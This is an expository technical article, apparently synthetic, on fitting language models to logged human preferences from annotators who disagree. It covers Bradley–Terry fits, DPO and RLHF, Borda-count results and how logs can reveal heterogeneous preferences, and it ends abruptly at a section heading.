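# Training and evaluating language models on logged preferences from people who disagree

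## What is a preference log, and what does it mean to fit it with one utility?

A preference log records human judgements of responses to prompts: which of two answers someone preferred, how someone ranked several answers, or how many people voted for each. Developers use these logs to train language models and, less often, to score them. Training on preferences happens in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example responses; preference fine-tuning, where it learns from human judgements; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference logs are used in preference fine-tuning, where quality depends on style and taste that are hard to write down as a rule.

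Human judgements are expensive, and a log of them remains after the model that produced the responses is retired. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) therefore asked, in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, whether feedback on one model's responses could be used to evaluate another model. This is difficult because the responses did not come from the model under study, and because the people who judged them did not all want the same thing. The standard methods address neither problem directly. They assume a single utility, meaning that each response has one score that holds for everyone.

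### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. The product of these probabilities along a response $y$ is the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this product to treat a language model as a policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. Here, an action is a complete response.

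Three policies come up often. The logging policy $\pi_0$ is whatever produced the responses in the log. The target policy $\pi$ is the model to be scored or trained. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the starting point of training, and training penalises $\pi$ for moving away from it. Much of the literature uses one symbol for both $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do so in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, but they note that the responses may come from an unknown source, a different model from the one in training, or several models. In those cases $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ need separate symbols.

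*Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents the POPE framework, replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean, so that long responses do not score low merely for being long. A response of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, then scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. These scores no longer add up to one over all responses, so they are not probabilities in the ordinary sense, although they are written with the same symbol.

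### What a record contains

The smallest useful record is $(x, y_1, y_2, z)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $z$ is a label that equals 1 if the annotator preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Some logs also record who the annotator was and which model wrote each response. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared their dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones: HH, a log of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM, whose annotators were recruited with demographic balance in mind.

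| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels separable by annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

HH and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so two people never judge the same pair and the logs don't directly record disagreement over it. A researcher can follow one person across prompts in PRISM but not in HH.

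The label can take several forms. The simplest is a choice between two responses. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four, so each person compared more responses for every prompt they read. The researchers had found early on that people could not give consistent absolute scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36. These pairs are far from independent, since they come from one person at one sitting. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the model overfit, so they switched to processing all pairs from one prompt together.

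Vote counts are a looser kind of label. Huang and colleagues use film, music and video-game reviews from Amazon and Reddit, with the item's description as the prompt, each review as a response and its number of helpful votes as the feedback. The logging policy is the crowd of people who wrote the reviews, and no formula gives the probability of each review. A vote count also does not show how many readers saw a review but did not vote for it, or whether the same readers liked different reviews. To train their baselines, the researchers had to convert the counts into the usual training data. They used the review with the most votes for supervised fine-tuning, and the reviews with the most and the fewest votes for direct preference optimisation. This conversion discards the margin, so 100 votes to 3 produces the same pair as 4 to 3.

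### One utility behind the labels

To learn from labels, a method needs some assumption about how people produce them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, variously called a reward or a utility, and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

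The formula follows from assuming that a person's judgement varies from one occasion to the next. Each time, the person values a response at $r(x,y) + q\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $q$ sets its size, and picks the response with the higher value. The difference of two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale has a logistic distribution, so the chance of choosing $y_1$ is $\sigma$ applied to the score gap divided by $q$. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which lets $q$ vary from prompt to prompt, notes that choices therefore identify only the gap relative to the noise, since doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. A large fitted gap may mean that people care a great deal, or only that they choose very consistently.

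Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. We can use fitted scores to compare two answers to the same question, but the scores on their own can't show that people are happier with the answers to one question than with the answers to another.

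For rankings, the Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ is the order from best to worst, then

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} \exp r(x,y_j)}.$$

The annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to $\exp r$, sets it aside, and picks again from the rest in the same way until every response is ranked. With $K=2$ responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The first pick alone describes the best-of-four choices of Ziegler and colleagues.

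Fitting then means finding the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. For pairs, a reward model (a network that outputs one number for a prompt and a response) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the log. The function $r$ takes a prompt and a response, and it has no argument for the person. This is all that "fitting with one utility" amounts to. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call it the "preference homogeneity assumption".

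### From scores to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the fitted scores and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

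The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent, which the labelers had not been asked to judge. It also keeps the policy among responses for which the reward model's scores are still valid, so it already partly addresses the problem with reused logs.

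The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that the reference model gives equally often and whose scores differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy prefers the better one by 2.7 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ by about 22,000 to 1. Small differences in score can thus become near-certainties in behaviour. In practice developers approach this solution by sampling fresh responses from the policy during training and letting the reward model score them. The human labels behind the reward model can be as old as before.

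Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no scores. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

and minimising it raises the probability of the example responses $y$. For InstructGPT, labelers wrote these examples themselves. With a preference log the natural choice is $y = y_w$, the winner of each comparison. SFT then ignores the loser, and with it any sign of whether the winner beat a strong rival or a hopeless one.

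Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both responses and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and Bradley–Terry needs only differences. Putting this expression into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives

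$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the winner's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the loser.

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO still fits a Bradley–Terry model with one utility, but the policy itself now represents that utility. The penalty is also implicit. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that it constrains the policy only at the optimum, not on the way there, which they connect with DPO's tendency to overfit.

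### Two separate problems

The logging policy $\pi_0$ appears in neither the SFT loss nor the DPO loss, although both losses average over responses it generated. Rafailov and colleagues assume that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generated the logged pairs. If the model that generated them is unavailable, they first run SFT on the preferred responses and use the result as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which reduces the mismatch between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ but does not remove it. According to Huang and colleagues, mismatch is normal because most preference datasets come from policies that differ substantially from the model under study.

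How much this matters depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared training on judgements of the original model's outputs with training on judgements collected as the policy changed. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained on fresh judgements 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a given style, fresh judgements made no real difference. One family of remedies weights each logged response by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy.

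Differences between people are a separate problem, which fresh responses do not solve. Shirali and colleagues write the utility of a person of type $u$ as $r(x,y;u)$. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then an average of logistic functions over types, which generally does not follow any single Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the annotators assign three responses utilities of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half value all three equally. The first response beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. A single utility that fits these two figures predicts that the first beats the third 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

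Not every split in the labels comes from lasting differences between people, however. The training labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after screening and detailed instructions. Ziegler and colleagues, choosing among four options in tasks they had designed themselves, agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Some of this disagreement is error or near-indifference. Averaging is a sensible response to error, but heterogeneous preferences need a different treatment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which two equal groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that imitates each group has the two figures reversed. The model's overall rate of 0.5 is correct, but its rate for each group is wrong.

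Reuse can be a problem without disagreement, as when one person labels an old model's responses. Disagreement also arises without reuse if a mixed crowd labels the target policy's own responses. In real logs the two problems interact, because people's disagreements are recorded only for responses that the logging policy supplied. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model never writes the first kind, nobody can tell from the log that anyone wanted it. Across 21 models, on average only 15% of sets of four responses sampled for everyday prompts included one that expressed traditional values.

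### A running example

A small example will keep the two problems separate. It has one prompt, two responses (A and B), and two groups of people who value the responses differently.

| | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Everyone picks the response they value more, without error. Group 1 values A slightly more, and group 2 values B much more. The log does not record groups, so it shows only that A wins 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit gives A a utility lead of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ and reproduces that win rate exactly. A single utility can match any win rate between two responses, so the misfit that revealed the mixture of annotators in the three-response case cannot appear here. Yet B's average utility is 0.34 higher than A's, provided that different people's utilities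 lie on a common scale, which no set of choices can establish.

Other populations would produce the same log. Everyone might share one utility and choose A six times in ten because their judgement is noisy, or group 2 might be the nearly indifferent group. A's 60% share also depends on people choosing without error. If people with the utilities in the table chose according to Bradley–Terry with noise of scale 1, group 1 would pick A about 52% of the time and group 2 about 27%, and A would win only 42% of the comparisons. The fitted utility would then rank B above A, though nobody's preferences had changed.

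## What do SFT, reward models and DPO learn from people who disagree?

With only two responses, as in the running example, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them as the majority does. A single set of scores usually cannot match every win rate among three or more responses, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores rank responses by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. Their result covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Here that is mainly the annotator's identity, but it also includes lapses of judgement and differing instructions.

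### The Borda count

As a voting rule, the Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. For a prompt with $K$ possible responses, the matching quantity is a response's average chance of beating a randomly drawn response:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y').$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$, and a response has a chance of 1/2 against itself.

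The proof is short. Suppose that the log has unlimited labels and covers all pairs equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. At the minimum of the reward-model loss, the derivative with respect to every score is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y') \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The right-hand side is $K$ times the Borda count. The left-hand side is the value of that total predicted from the scores, and it rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The fitted scores reproduce each response's overall win rate even where they mispredict particular pairs.

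DPO fits the same model with the policy in place of the scores, and Shirali and colleagues showed that the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ therefore also follows the Borda order. They did not assume that all pairs are equally common, so the rival $y'$ is drawn from the distribution that produced the logged responses. The logging policy therefore affects which response ranks highest, even though it does not appear in the DPO loss.

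If people choose without error, a response's Borda count is its percentile in each person's ranking, averaged over people. Someone's top-ranked response therefore gets the same score from them whether they love it or only narrowly prefer it to the rest.

### When the ranking departs from mean utility

Borda count and mean utility sometimes rank responses in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that they do if people's deviations from the mean utility of each response are independent from one response to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution for all responses. Random error roughly meets this condition, but lasting differences between people often don't, because they concentrate on particular responses. For example, a chatbot that advises on college admissions might learn from customers who are mostly well off. The well-off customers would rather not read about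 the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out helps them slightly and harms poorer students a great deal, but the pooled labels favour leaving it out.

In that example, a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones. In a second example from the same work, the majority prefers the option with higher mean utility in every pair, and the fit is still wrong.

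| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Response 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time. Response 2 loses to response 1 but wins 90% of the time against response 3, which gives it the highest Borda count. An exact Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses scores of 1.03, 1.17 and 0. Starting from a uniform reference model, a policy trained on those scores yields an average utility of 3.96 at $\beta = 1$ and 3.40 at $\beta = 0.1$. Picking a response at random yields 3.6, so the stronger optimisation at $\beta = 0.1$ leaves people worse off on average than no training.

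Response 1 would win if response 3 were left out, even though only one person in ten likes response 3 best. Shirali and colleagues give a case in which raising a third response's share of the log from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. They also looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as responses and estimating a utility for each political group. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could reorder the Borda ranking in 306 questions and change the top option in 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough.

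Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility a single fitted reward can lose. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities multiplied by a number $\kappa$. A higher $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF, and of DPO, is at most

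$$\left(\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}\right)^{2}.$$

The bound is 1.17 at $\kappa = 1$, where the largest possible utility gap produces a 73% preference, and 6.4 at $\kappa = 5$, where the same gap produces a 99% preference. Noisy choosers are thus easier to serve than consistent ones, because their win rates still reflect how much they care, while consistent choosers give nearly the same labels for moderate and large gaps. If each person labels one pair and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below the square root of this bound.

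With a KL penalty, RLHF's worst-case loss grows exponentially in $\kappa$. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a log made up mostly of comparisons against one popular response that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but becomes less accurate on the other two responses. Because the policy has to stay close to the reference model, it must choose between those two. The example is constructed to be extreme, and it requires logged responses distributed very differently from the reference model's. Whether the loss can be exponential when the two distributions match is an open question.

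### An experiment with two kinds of label

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH, the log of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, to test the effect of hidden context. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in one part of the log and the more harmless response in the other. A reward model trained on the pooled data isn't given the instruction behind each judgement. It could initially predict the instruction from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective.

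They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model, into reward models using the helpful labels, the harmless labels or both. They tested each reward model on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful one higher.

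They also tried a remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one score. In the version with a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, the predicted win rate is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility values. The risk-averse variants score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, so a response that pleases under one objective and offends under the other scores low.

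| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A reward model trained on the pooled preferences scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. Modelling the spread of utilities did not lower that rate by itself, and scoring responses by their average utility would not have helped. Scoring each response by a low percentile of its utility distribution did lower the rate, a choice that gives weight to the objective the response serves worst.

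The distributions also helped detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that differences between responses explain, with the rest due to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpful labels and 0.77 on harmless labels, but 0.53 on both together. For the categorical model, it was 0.63 on helpful labels, 0.53 on harmless labels and 0.41 on both.

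The relabelling made the conflict sharper than it is in the original log, so these figures demonstrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how large its effect usually is. The researchers also scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot. The method needs patterns across many comparisons to estimate a spread. In the running example, A's 60% win rate is not enough, because countless combinations of means and variances predict it.

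### From scores to probabilities

A ranking does not yet determine how often a policy gives each response. For two responses, an exact DPO fit gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A reward model followed by exact optimisation with a KL penalty gives the same result. The table shows how often each method would give A in the running example, starting from a reference model that gives A and B equally often. SFT has no $\beta$, so its figures do not change.

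| Training method | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on every winning response | 60% | 60% |
| SFT on only the top-voted response | 100% | 100% |
| DPO, or a reward model with a KL penalty | 60% | 98% |
| Mean utility with a KL penalty, if utilities were known | 42% | 3% |

At $\beta = 1$, DPO reproduces the vote shares only if the reference model is uniform, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If the reference model gave B nine times as often as A, the policy trained at $\beta = 1$ would give A 14% of the time, even though A won 60% of the vote. Real reference models are often more lopsided. When the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability. They suspect this is due to response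 length, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. They use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the policy almost never gives the minority's response, even when the reward model has captured the split correctly. Without a KL penalty, the policy would always give the majority's response, even if the majority were only 51%.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp r(x,y)$. The bonus made the small model OPT-1.3B produce gibberish when it was applied to all text. They then restricted it to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, which kept the text natural. On Llama-2-7B, the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57.

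However, a policy that matches the vote split doesn't necessarily serve the voters best. A policy that gives A 60% of the time, whoever is asking, gives 52% of people the response they prefer ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$), while one that always gives A satisfies 60%. But the mixed policy has the higher average utility, 0.74 compared with 0.60, because group 2 values B so highly.

SFT on winners optimises weakly. In a log with many possible responses, where pairs are independent draws from the logging policy, it gives each response a probability of about $2\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathrm{BC}(y)$. It uses the same Borda count, but no response's probability can more than double, which helps when the ranking is wrong. In the three-response example, with all pairs equally common, SFT on winners yields an average utility of 3.95, compared with 3.40 for DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. SFT on only the top-voted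 response, which Huang and colleagues used as a baseline for POPE, lacks this protection.

The DPO figures assume an exact fit to a win rate of 60%, which requires many labels on the same pair or a network that pools similar prompts. Pairs in HH and PRISM have only one label each, so their win rate is 100%, and the DPO loss on them keeps falling as the policy's odds grow, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this tendency towards deterministic answers and identity policy optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed to counter it. IPO maximises the average chance of beating a logged rival, minus a KL penalty. This chance cannot exceed 1, which limits how far it can push the policy. With A and B equally common as rivals, IPO would give A 52% of the time at a penalty strength of 1 and 73% at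 0.1. But the average chance of beating a rival is the Borda count, so IPO keeps the Borda ranking and changes only how strongly the policy follows it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) sets out that the distribution of rivals is an explicit part of the IPO objective.

### Learning one policy for the average user

Shirali and colleagues ask whether a better method could find the policy that maximises average utility minus the usual KL penalty. They assume a limited number of user types, each with its own Bradley–Terry utilities. A method is consistent if it converges to this optimal policy as the data grow.

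They chose the average because labels reveal each type's utilities only up to a constant, so adding a constant to one type's utilities should not change how the objective ranks the options. Simple and weighted averages meet this requirement, and under mild conditions nothing else does. Maximising the utility of the worst-off type does not. In the running example, that rule picks B because A leaves group 2 with 0. Adding 5 to both of group 2's utilities changes nobody's choices, but it makes the rule pick A. The average still depends on the assumption that all types choose with the same amount of noise.

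Even with that assumption, anonymous labels are not enough. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B two times in three, and the other 10% choose A once in a thousand. A wins 60% of the comparisons, the same as in a population where everyone chooses A 60% of the time. Yet A's average utility is 0.07 below B's in the first population and 0.41 above it in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that no fixed number of anonymous labels can guarantee a better ranking than a random guess. They take any population, multiply its utilities by a large number, and add indifferent people until the average returns to its original value. The labels then look like coin flips, whichever response the average favours.

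Two labels from the same person already help. If $m$ is the average utility gap between two responses and $V$ is its variance across people, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V.$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. The corrected version estimates $V$ with a second network, which learns how often the same person gives a particular pair of answers to two comparisons. PRISM and Community Alignment contain enough information to train this network, but HH does not. The correction is approximate and works best when people's utility gaps do not differ too much. In a simulation with three user types, DPO favoured a compromise with lower average utility, and the corrected version shifted to the responses with higher average utility.

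Full consistency requires much more. Suppose that one representative of every type labels every pair, and that the types are equally common. When all of them agree, the probability that they prefer $y_1$ is $\sigma$ applied to the sum of their utility gaps. DPO training on only the unanimous pairs, with the loss's scale adjusted for the number of types, therefore converges on the right policy, but it discards every pair on which anyone disagrees. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any consistent loss must discard these pairs if it trains the policy directly from such labels and uses the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

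Keeping only the pairs on which all types agree can discard most of the data. If all types are nearly indifferent, three of them agree on about 25% of pairs and ten on about 0.2%. In the running example, where people choose without error, the two groups never agree and no data remain. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with the new loss on simulated labels from three types raised agreement with the true average to 71.7%, from 67.4% with ordinary DPO. But this experiment did not measure the effect of discarding data, because the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed. The new loss therefore had as many training pairs as DPO but used far more labels.

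The theorem does not apply to indirect methods. For example, a developer can fit one reward model per annotator type, average the scores, relabel the log with the average and then run DPO. This uses all the labels but requires training and storing several models, and it works only if the developer can tell each annotator's type.

### The case for averaging

Much of the disagreement in a log may be error. If the errors behave alike for all responses, pooling cancels them and the Borda order is the right one. Disagreement persists even when the objective is fixed. When GPT-3.5 relabelled HH comparisons by the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which Siththaranjan and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators in the original project. Even where groups do differ, the Borda ranking may still match the ranking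 by average utility. Shirali and colleagues found that it did for most of the Pew questions, possibly because the political groups had answered so similarly.

There is also a good practical argument for aggregating preferences, which is that a system that cannot tell its users apart must treat them all alike and needs some rule for deciding what they get. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable even where personalisation is possible, for example on matters of truth or safety. Neither point favours the Borda count over any other rule. The best defence of the Borda count is that it limits the influence of intense preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, although they note that annotators can sway a Borda count by misreporting what they prefer.

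The argument from error is the strongest of these, but whether it holds depends on the particular log and can't be shown from anonymous labels. Telling error from lasting differences between people requires, at a minimum, several labels from the same people.

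## What can a log reveal about who disagrees?

The 60/40 split in the running example could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from undecided people who would each pick A six times in ten. An anonymous log with one comparison per person looks the same in both cases, however many labels it contains.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much such a log leaves open. They score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and describe the people behind the labels with three numbers. The average score $\mu$ is 0.2 for a 60/40 split. Lasting disagreement $\tau$ is the variance, from person to person, of the average score that each would give if asked many times. The third number, $\alpha$, is the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people who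 are forced to choose in that situation flip a fair coin. The log determines $\mu$, but $\tau$ and $\alpha$ can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

Three very different populations therefore fit the same 60/40 split:

| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Chance that one person, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
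| 60% firmly for A, 40% firmly for B | 0.96 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone undecided, leaning towards A | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| 20% firmly for A, 80% with no preference | 0.16 | 0.8 | 40% |

Two different people disagree 48% of the time in all three populations. One person asked the same question twice disagrees with themselves less often, by exactly $\tau/2$, so we can calculate $\tau$ from repeated questions. Measuring $\alpha$ requires a "neither" option, because people with mild but stable preferences could also produce the 40% in the last row.

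Saravanan and colleagues simulated three types of question: those that called for averaging, personalising or asking more. Each question had 512 single labels and at most 64 of each richer kind of data, repeats and "neither" answers. A rule that used both richer kinds reliably distinguished the three types, while a rule that used only the single labels did little better than chance. The simulations follow the model's own assumptions, including that a person's two answers are independent once their tastes are fixed. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look firm even if they were undecided.

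### Choices among three responses

A different kind of question can also break the tie, even if each person answers only once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes that each person scores a response by weighting its features, such as brevity or warmth, and then chooses with some randomness, as described by the Plackett–Luce model. The paper examines whether one can infer from a log how these weights are distributed across people.

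Pairs cannot reveal who disagrees. For example, a polarised population might have 60% of people with weights $\theta$ and 40% with the exact opposite, $-\theta$. A mostly indifferent population might have 20% with weights $\theta$ and 80% with weights of zero, who choose at random. If someone with weights $\theta$ picks the first of two responses with probability $p$, the polarised population picks it with probability $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$ and the indifferent one with probability $0.2p + 0.4$. Both equal $0.4 + 0.2p$, so the two populations pick the first response with the same probability for every possible pair, not only the pairs in the log.

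Now suppose that people choose their favourite of three responses, which someone with weights $\theta$ scores at 2, 0 and −2.

| | Scored 2 | Scored 0 | Scored −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised population | 53% | 12% | 36% |
| Mostly indifferent population | 44% | 29% | 27% |

People with strong views in either direction rarely pick the middle response, but indifferent people pick it a third of the time. A pair has no middle response, so it cannot show this difference.

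Fox and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2012, in econometric work on consumer choice. If infinitely many people each make one choice among three or more options, their choices determine the full distribution of weights. The theorem requires scores that are linear in known features, features that vary freely in every direction, and a distribution of weights without very heavy tails. The responses people see must also be independent of their preferences. Logs from public chat services probably break this condition, because users write their own prompts. The noise must also have the assumed form. If people with strong views sometimes chose a compromise out of politeness, the method would misclassify them as indifferent.

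Some logs already contain choices of this kind, such as the InstructGPT rankings and the best-of-four choices of Ziegler and colleagues. Reward-model training usually splits each ranking into pairs and pools them, which discards the information the theorem relies on.

The theorem concerns the shares of different preferences in the population, not which person holds each one. Pairs can also identify an individual's preferences, but only with many varied comparisons from that person. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number required grows with the number of features.

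### Finding types with expectation-maximisation DPO

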